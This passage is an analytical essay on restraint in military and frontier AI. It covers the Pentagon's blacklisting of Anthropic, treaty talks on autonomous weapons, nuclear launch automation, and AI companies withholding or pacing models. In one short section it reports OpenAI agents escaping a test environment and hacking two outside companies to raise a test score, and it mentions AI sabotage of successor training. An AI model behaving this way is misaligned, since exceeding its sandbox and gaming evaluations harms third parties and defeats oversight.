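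The Pentagon held that the government decides how to use its tools within the law, and that no supplier may have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that the military call the company in real time to ask for exceptions. At a hearing in May 2026, the government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argued that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier the military depends on should not control lawful uses of its product.

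The argument is serious because an army cannot base its plans on a tool whose terms of use may change in a crisis. But a limit to "lawful" uses does little to restrict autonomous weapons, since neither US law nor the Pentagon's own directive forbids them. The disagreement was therefore substantive, even if the Pentagon had no plan to put Claude in charge of a weapon.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Using the Act would mean treating Anthropic as essential to national security, although the supply chain label would mark it as a danger.

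Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the latest draft of a contract: "I think we are very close here."

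Anthropic estimated that the measures put "hundreds of millions, or even multiple billions, of dollars" in 2026 revenue at risk, NDTV reported in *Anthropic Turns To Court After Pentagon's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company about the supply-chain risk label. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft risked nothing comparable when they limited police use of facial recognition.

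xAI had already agreed to the Pentagon's terms for classified work. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic and said it had secured limits similar to Anthropic's. But the clause OpenAI published bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, so the clause may forbid very little. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to staff that later leaked.

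Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. They reached opposite results:

| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court |
| Law behind the designation | Military procurement law (Section 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | Blocked the measures on 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
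| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. The Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose penalties this broad. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the evidence showed that it could not, because the company has no access to a model once the military has installed it.

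That finding helped Anthropic in court but also exposed a weakness in its restraint. Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude and cannot technically enforce its two limits on that use. The limits were promises in a contract, and the company might never have learned of a breach.

The appeals court in Washington held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). In April it had weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military supplies during a war. Its September ruling keeps the restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*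 (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and it was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Meanwhile, other parts of the government had kept talking to Anthropic. By April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency and NASA were using Mythos, a powerful model that the company had held back from general release.

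### The UN talks on a treaty

A treaty would bind governments as well as suppliers. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already bans blinding lasers. Most supporters of a new treaty want it to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. It would ban those whose effects their users cannot adequately predict or control. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, would also ban those that target people. Other autonomous weapons, such as missile defence systems on warships, would remain legal, with limits on their targets, on how long and over what area they operate, and on their use near civilians.

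More than 120 countries support a binding treaty, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for one by 2026. In November 2025, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 156 to 5 for a resolution calling for progress toward an agreement. The United States and Russia voted against it, though the United States had supported an earlier resolution in 2023.

Opponents of a ban include the countries with the most to lose from it. The United States, Russia, India and Israel have argued in various ways that the existing laws of war are enough, since they already prohibit attacking civilians and using weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. American officials add that a ban could rule out weapons that would reduce civilian deaths. According to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has been central to the US position in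 the talks. Treaty supporters prefer "meaningful human control", which suggests that a person can affect the individual attack.

China has said it supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but it defines the banned weapons very narrowly. A weapon would qualify only if it were indiscriminate in its effects and impossible to switch off once started, among other criteria. Militaries have little reason to want such a weapon, so the ban would barely constrain China.

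The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, so one country can block a treaty. The group's mandate called for it to finish its work before a review conference in November 2026. Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions did in 1997 and 2008, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither of those treaties. A treaty on autonomous weapons would also be harder to verify. Inspectors can count landmines, but they cannot tell from the outside whether a drone needs a human order to attack, and a software update can change whether it does.

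### Whether autonomous weapons could spare civilians

The American claim about civilian deaths has a respectable source in Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who has argued for years that machines could one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. Some soldiers shoot too early out of fear, and some kill out of anger or revenge. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it could hold fire until it had confirmed that someone was armed, even if waiting meant being destroyed. It could also record what happened, which would make crimes harder to hide.

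In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, who served in a US Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues for keeping human judgment in war. That judgment is fallible, and the mistake in the title was made by people.

Opponents reply that recognizing a rifle is easier than recognizing intent. A soldier must also understand that a man with a rifle is guarding his sheep, or that a wounded fighter is trying to surrender, and an enemy will disguise such signs. Mistakes may also spread further than a single soldier's would, because a software fault can affect every drone that runs the software before anyone notices. And if governments can attack without risking their own troops, they may do it more often, so that total civilian deaths rise even if each attack kills fewer people.

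Many of the benefits of autonomous weapons do not require autonomy. A remotely piloted drone has no crew to protect, can record everything and can wait as long as its fuel lasts. Its sensors can warn the pilot about a child near the target, and software could block a strike while leaving the decision to launch one with a person. The humanitarian case for removing that person is strongest where the radio link fails or there is too little time for a person to decide, but those are also the conditions in which the weapon is least able to refer an uncertain case to a person.

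Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object even to one that made fewer mistakes than any soldier, because they think a machine should not decide to kill a human. Arkin disagrees, but has supported a moratorium until these weapons can meet the standards of the laws of war. Armies would need a way to test whether they do, but peacetime exercises contain no real civilians and no enemy trying to fool the machine.

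## Nuclear launch

Governments mostly agree that a person should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, even when they differ on autonomous drones. As far as outsiders know, no country lets a machine make that decision, though the Soviet Union considered it in the 1980s.

### Why a state might automate a launch

A ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 10 to 15. A government that wants to fire back before the missiles land also needs time to launch its own. The National Security Archive's *Launch on Warning Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019) cites a 1975 estimate that American missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

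Suppose detecting and checking the attack takes another three minutes. The president then has about 20 minutes to decide how to respond to missiles from Russia, but five at most if they are coming from a nearby submarine, whereas software could decide in seconds.

Speed matters less to a government that is sure it can retaliate after an attack. But a government may doubt that it can, because the attack could destroy its missiles or kill everyone with the authority to launch them. Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer who became an expert on nuclear command, thought the danger of losing everyone with launch authority was severe for both sides in the Cold War. Blair (2014) described secret American studies which concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill US leaders and destroy the means of sending launch orders.

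A machine that retaliates by itself would remove the enemy's reason to kill the leaders first. In 2019 two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that the United States might need one because warning times were shrinking. Britain deals with the same problem without a machine. Each of its missile submarines carries a sealed letter from the prime minister that tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. This works because a submarine at sea is hard to find, so the commander does not have to hurry.

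### The Soviet Perimeter system

Perimeter, which Western writers often call the "Dead Hand", was a Soviet system for ordering a nuclear launch after an attack had cut other lines of communication. Its most distinctive part was a set of command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and could send the launch order to missile silos. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* notes that the United States had similar rockets.

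*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by the Russian arms expert Pavel Podvig, explains how the Soviet Union could have retaliated without its leaders:

| Step | Who or what performed it |
|---|---|
| Authorizing retaliation in advance, during a crisis | The supreme commander |
| Confirming that contact with the supreme commander was lost | Equipment |
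| Detecting nuclear explosions on Soviet territory | Sensors |
| Ordering the launch | Officers at a surviving command centre |
| Sending the order to the missile fields | Command rockets, which transmitted for 20 to 50 minutes |
| Launching missiles from silos | Equipment, without help from the local crew |

The officers at the command centre were therefore the last people who could prevent a launch. An earlier plan would have left them out. The supreme commander would have switched Perimeter on at the first signs of an attack, and the command rockets would have launched automatically unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. The chapter reports that the Soviet Union rejected this plan for fear that nobody would be able to stop the process.

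*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a related idea from the 1980s, in which the Soviet Union would have switched on an automatic mode during a dangerous period and told its adversary, because a secret system could not deter anyone. Soviet documents show that the idea had too little support among the leadership and that the system never operated this way.

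The evidence for all this is thin. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, published in The New York Times, Blair (1993) wrote that the system could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were dead. According to the 2001 chapter, it could not, but much of the chapter's information on Russian command came from Blair's other work, and its notes acknowledge that there was "almost no information" on the subject. Podvig's later account draws on better evidence, Soviet documents and interviews, but it also differs from the book he edited. The chapter treats launching on warning, before enemy missiles land, as the main Soviet option, whereas Podvig wrote in 2025 that Soviet planners had rejected this in favour of waiting for the first explosions.

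A person most likely had to give Perimeter's launch order, but outsiders do not know how much freedom that person had. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarizing a 2009 article in Wired, described a single man in a bunker with a launch button. If his instruments showed nuclear explosions and nobody in Moscow answered, he would have had little reason to refuse and no time to investigate. Russia's missile commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but its present design is secret.

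### The false alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer at a Soviet command centre reported that a satellite had detected a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more and issued a "missile attack" warning. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. But the satellite's visual picture did not confirm the launches, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported that the alarm was false. Investigators later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

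Petrov doubted the alarm for reasons the computer did not take into account. He thought a surprise attack unlikely, even in a tense year, and expected a real one to involve far more than a handful of missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and that false alarms happened. A programmer could have put some of this into the software, for example by making it ignore small attacks, but would have had to anticipate this kind of mistake.

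Many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, but Podvig considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated". The alarm had apparently already reached the General Staff automatically, and officers there would probably have recognized it as false without Petrov's help. Even if they had believed it, they could not have launched at once, because in peacetime Soviet missile forces physically could not carry out a launch order until the leadership sent a preliminary command. After sending it, the leaders would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before ordering a launch.

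The episode also does not show that a person would usually make the right choice. Petrov believed that most of his colleagues, who had a military rather than a civilian education, would have started a war, according to Engadget's *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*, a book extract. Nobody tested that belief. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty Soviet command centres. All but one recognized the mistake, and the remaining centre put its unit on alert.

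People also cause false alarms. In January 1978, the commander of a Soviet radar station ran its computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The station reported a missile attack from China to every higher command centre. Officers cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed.

Together, these cases are stronger evidence for keeping a person in the chain than Petrov's story alone. They also suggest that the Soviet procedure of waiting for confirmation protected the world at least as much as any one officer's judgment did.

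### What governments have promised

Western governments made their main commitments in 2022, and the United States and China reached a narrower understanding two years later:

| Commitment | What it covers | Form |
|---|---|---|
| British defence AI policy, June 2022 | Political control of British nuclear weapons | Government policy |
| US, British and French paper, July 2022 | All actions critical to informing or carrying out a decision on nuclear use | Joint political statement |
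| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | The same actions, for a president's decision to start or end nuclear use | Government policy |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Separate summaries of a meeting |
| US defence act, December 2024 | Weapons' functions, checks that orders are genuine, and the human action needed to carry out a president's decision | Statement of policy in law |

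The most important difference is whether a commitment covers "informing" a decision. The joint paper and the US review do, so on a plain reading they require human involvement in critical parts of early warning and planning. The understanding between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping does not cover informing. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China and the United States could both keep that commitment while relying on AI to determine whether they were under attack.

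Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made such a statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The Chinese summary, which appears beside the American one in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, contains almost the same sentence but leaves out a second one, in which the leaders stressed the need to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". The shared commitment therefore covers only nuclear weapons.

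The US defence act is harder to abandon than a presidential policy because only Congress can repeal it. But under the act AI merely "should not" compromise nuclear safeguards, and there is no penalty if it does. The Senate committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 would prohibit AI from making the decision to launch. The American government has dropped a commitment before. In February 2023 it included human control of nuclear weapons in a proposed international declaration on military AI, but left this out of the version that other countries endorsed that November.

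Russia has not made a comparable pledge about AI. According to a 2019 paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, its forces formally use nuclear weapons only when the country's top political and military leaders decide to. Since 2020, its published doctrine has allowed a nuclear response to reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and in 2024 this was extended to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks Russia may have meant these passages mainly to make attackers uncertain, but they allow its leaders to act on warning data alone.

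In November 2026 President Vladimir Putin met Xi and President Donald Trump in Shenzhen. Xinhua published the full text of their agreement as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The three countries will hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, but the declaration does not mention AI. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reported that the countries set no date for the talks and made no arms-control commitments.

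The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than the 2024 understanding because it covers conventional weapons, but weaker because a person can be involved without being in control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

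At an earlier meeting in September, the two governments had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that these measures include no enforcement or verification. She considers them useful for reducing misunderstandings but does not regard them as arms control.

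### Why this restraint costs little

Deterrence depends on an enemy believing that retaliation will come, even if it comes hours later, so a country with submarines at sea can let its leaders wait. In one document, Soviet planners assumed that only about 15% of their mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. With such a force, a country loses very little by keeping people in charge of launch decisions, even if its rival automates them. By contrast, an army that relies on piloted drones can lose a battle to an army with autonomous ones.

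A mistaken launch would also be a disaster for the country that made it. If Soviet software had fired missiles in September 1983, American missiles would probably have hit the Soviet Union within the hour. Robodebt's errors, by contrast, fell mostly on people who had no say in the system. Leaders also have a more selfish reason not to automate the launch decision, because they would give up their most important power if a machine could start a nuclear war. These incentives predate modern AI. When Soviet engineers designed their command system, they aimed to make an unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

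Blair's work is the best reason to doubt that countries always give up little by not automating launch. If an attack kills the leaders and cuts communications, surviving missiles may be useless because nobody can order their launch. This danger is greater for countries with few missiles and no safe submarines. A 2022 North Korean law calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the country's nuclear command. This may mean standing orders to officers rather than a machine, but it shows that a weaker country can see a threat to its leaders' survival as a reason to give up control. Better submarine tracking could put stronger countries in a similar position.

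### How AI can shape a human decision

As with drones, inspectors cannot tell from the outside whether a missile needs a human order to launch. New START, the US-Russian treaty that at least let them count warheads, expired in February 2026. Governments also have good reason to hide their command software, since anyone who studied it might learn how to disable it. Four decades after Perimeter's development, experts still cannot say exactly what it could do.

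Even a government that keeps its promise can let software influence the decision to launch. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the effects of military AI depend more on organizations than on any one model. Its *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons by itself, though they have not formally renounced one. Governments find it much harder to rule out an algorithm that combines warning data, estimates the chance of an attack and drafts a list of responses, because it could also help leaders avoid mistakes.

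In the early 1980s, the KGB fed intelligence into a computer model meant to reveal American preparations for a surprise attack. The agency told its officers abroad to look for signs such as lights on late in government buildings. Some reported these signs without believing that an attack was coming, and their reports made the danger look greater in Moscow. People still made every decision, but the system gave them distorted information.

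More accurate software would help, though less than its accuracy suggests. Suppose the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year, and a warning system always detects an attack but also gives a false alarm once every ten years. Only about 1% of its alarms will be real. If AI makes false alarms 100 times rarer, half the alarms will still be false. Officers may then spend their whole careers without seeing a false alarm, and they will have less reason than Petrov to doubt the next alarm.

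Petrov could also compare the computer's warning with a picture that the software had not interpreted. If a single system processes the pictures, the radar data and the intelligence reports, an officer who doubts its warning may have nothing independent to check it against.

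## AI companies that hold back their own models

An AI company that withholds a model keeps customers from delegating any decisions to it, whereas keeping a person in charge of nuclear launches reserves only one decision for humans. A company can also limit the use of AI in its own research, so that people still choose which experiments to run, what data to train on and whether to build the next model. AI companies have withheld models several times since 2019, but limits on using AI to improve AI are new and have so far been very brief.

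### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text, but released only a small version of it. The company worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. Over the next nine months it released larger versions one at a time and watched for misuse. It published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

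By then, two recent graduates of Brown University had already built and published their own copy of the full-size model, using about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI had therefore controlled access for only six months. The lack of misuse suggests OpenAI had overestimated the danger, though it could not have known this in advance.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had more specific evidence of danger when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, in April 2026. It called the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting software flaws, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Someone who discovers an unknown flaw in a popular program can break into many of the computers that run it until the program's maker writes a fix and users install it.

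Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave access only to a consortium called Project Glasswing, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). WaveSpeed, an AI vendor, lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the members. Members could use the model to find and fix software flaws before attackers had anything similar. Organizations outside the consortium benefited mainly if they used software that a member had repaired.

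The company did not plan to release this model to the public, but it hoped to offer others of the same class once it could do so safely. This was in effect a moratorium on public release of the whole class until safeguards improved.

The moratorium lasted less than three months. On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Its safeguards are meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or getting answers to sensitive questions about biology. A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers received Mythos 5, a version with some of the safeguards lifted. Anthropic was now restricting what the public could do with the model instead of who could use it, which protects people only if the safeguards are hard to get around. By late November, it had paused the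 general release of newer frontier (most advanced) models until it improved the software that screens for misuse.

OpenAI soon had models with dangerous hacking skills too. On 21 July it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. The incident suggests that Anthropic's restraint gave defenders a head start of a few months at most, though it does not allow a direct comparison with Mythos Preview.

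### Risks from models that stay inside the company

The OpenAI agents caused the damage during an internal test, so keeping them from the public would not have protected Hugging Face. Withholding a model stops customers from misusing it or handing decisions to it. But outsiders can still steal the model, employees can misuse it, and it can cause harm while the company tests it or uses it internally.

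In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic considers sabotage by AI most relevant, in the near term, to systems that AI companies use extensively themselves. Such a system could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence staff use to judge whether those successors are safe. The policy also recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers restrict what insiders, including the chief executive, can do with their models.

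If a company keeps a model out of its research, the model has less chance to shape its successor and cannot speed up the research. However, the model can still be stolen, and customers can still misuse it if it is already on sale. The only way to avoid all these risks is not to train the model, and several companies have promised that they will not train models in some circumstances.

### Written promises to stop

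*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI-evaluation non-profit METR, lists conditions for halting development among the features that companies' safety policies share. Typically, a company names a dangerous ability, tests its models for it, and promises to halt development if a model acquires the ability before the right safeguards are ready.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, reports that Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023 and that 11 other companies have followed. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to build or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. The same week, it risked large losses to keep two much narrower limits on military use.

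The main developers' conditions differ in how much they depend on rivals:

| Policy | When the company would stop or delay | What rivals can change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | When it lacks the safeguards a model requires | It could lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same threshold without equivalent ones |
| Anthropic, 2026 | When it has a clear lead but no strong case for safety, or when its safeguards are weaker than those of rivals who all have strong ones | Both conditions depend on what rivals are doing |
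| OpenAI, 2025 | At its "Critical" risk level, until it has specified adequate safeguards | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | It may pause if the available safeguards are not enough | Its use of the policy may depend on whether others adopt similar rules |

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for its change. Its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this did not prove that the risk was high. Governments had acted slowly. Some of the safeguards it would eventually need, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve.

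Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued in the new policy that if a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The old promise was weaker than many people thought because, as Williams and Freund point out, it always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic later broadened it to cover any rival about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic therefore used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals were careless, whereas it now starts from looser ones that it will tighten if rivals are careful or far behind.

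Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. A company that must stop when it crosses a threshold has a reason to deny having crossed it, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise nobody will keep. They also valued the regular risk reports that Anthropic introduced, which cover some models it uses only internally. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher, describing the company in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* as "basically giving up on hard commitments".

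Anthropic's earlier promise had some force despite its escape clause, because the company would have had to invoke the clause in public and defend doing so. The new conditions are much easier to avoid. Anthropic has to delay because of its lead only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a similar model, and such evidence is hard to get because competitors keep their projects secret. If Anthropic is slightly ahead of a single careless rival, neither condition applies. In April, Anthropic added that it might pause in other cases too, but it can choose whether to do so.

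### What happened at the threshold

These conditions apply to models that Anthropic calls "highly capable". A model meets this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as met if AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress and that progress seems likely to accelerate further. For example, if AI development normally became nine times more effective in a year, doubling the pace would make it 81 times more effective in a year, because two years of ninefold gains would fit into one.

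In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to AP (2026). METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had given it extensive access but had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

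On 9 November Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet its threshold by itself. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on how fast its work was advancing and what it expected of future models, not on evidence from the models it already had.

The 2025 policy would have applied earlier, once a model could do the job of an entry-level researcher, and would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Under the 2026 policy, once the higher threshold is met, Anthropic must work toward its published safety goals and report on them, but it must stop only if one of the conditions about rivals also applies. Anthropic delayed its next model soon afterwards, but said the delay was voluntary.

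### Proposals to slow AI research

AI researchers worry especially about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models that then build even better ones. Progress could become too fast for people to check each model before it helps build the next.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. A few days later, Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI endorsed the idea, saying that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier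 Lab Employee Open Letter*.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He wrote that researchers could now make good use of an extra year or two. He was alarmed by the speed of progress since the summer and by the Hugging Face incident, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over huge numbers of computers across the internet.

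On 30 November Amodei proposed a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes its main parts. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block a release or a training run, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies could not proceed with a model if its abilities had outgrown its safeguards. They would also have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.

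According to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026), Amodei suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic will try only 14. During that time, the company may still use the new model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes the gap as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors.

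How much a wait slows research depends on how much better the new model is, because researchers can keep using the old one in the meantime. Suppose the new model lets them work twice as fast as the old one:

| Wait | If the next model takes 120 days with the new model's help | If it takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 30 days |
| 14 days | 127 days | 37 days |
| 60 days | 150 days | 60 days |
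| 90 days | 165 days | 60 days |

In this example, Anthropic's 14-day wait adds about 6% to a 120-day project and 23% to a 30-day one. A 60-day wait would double the length of the 30-day project, because researchers would finish it with the old model before they could use the new one. A fixed wait therefore has little effect at first but a larger one as research speeds up, which is when people most need time to check the results.

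The rule would be hard to enforce. A better way of training models to follow instructions can make them both safer and more capable, so a company could describe much of its ordinary research as safety work. It could also release a series of small improvements, none large enough to trigger the rule. Evaluators inside the company might notice if they had access to its research plans.

Anthropic also postponed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 additional staff to safety and security. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Investors did not seem worried, since the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Anthropic describes its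 measures as experiments, so it can end them at any time.

### The "regulatory capture" objection

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape their industry's rules to suit themselves, often by making it harder for others to compete. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such rules. When Amodei published his first essay, Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He accepted that commercial competition was dangerous but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself.

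The objection is stronger for some parts of the plan than for others. Risk assessments and resident evaluators cost a small company more, relative to its revenue, than a large one. The law would apply only near the frontier, which would spare most small companies but not a new rival trying to catch up with the leaders. A waiting period would mainly hurt whoever had the best model, because companies behind it could keep catching up while the leader waited.

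Amodei also asked for rules that a company seeking protection would be unlikely to want. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Even a self-interested company can propose a good rule. Karpf mainly objects to letting the industry set its own pace, and Congress could address that objection by giving an independent agency the power to set the length of the wait.

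### The case for a full halt

Other critics think slowing down is not enough. The mathematician Olle Häggström compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He argued that a driver who cannot see the edge should stop, but that Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50. After the November essay, he revised that figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He supposed that once self-improvement took off, it might take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, so six 14-day waits would delay that by at most 84 days.

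More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading, and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety, spoke at the protest. A week earlier, Public Citizen and other non-profits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal. A win for the plaintiffs would not stop Chinese developers, and it would give executives a reason to be less open about danger.

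Amodei considers a full halt "both infeasible and undesirable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts the last point without arguing for it, and thinks that Anthropic makes others race when it races ahead to set a good example.

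The argument about China supports a limited slowdown better than racing at full speed. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If a 60-day wait delayed each new model by 30 days, as in the example above, and Chinese companies kept their current pace, a six-month lead would last about six generations of models. An indefinite halt would erase that lead in six months unless China stopped too. Supporters of a halt can reply that if nobody can control such a system, it matters little which country builds it first.

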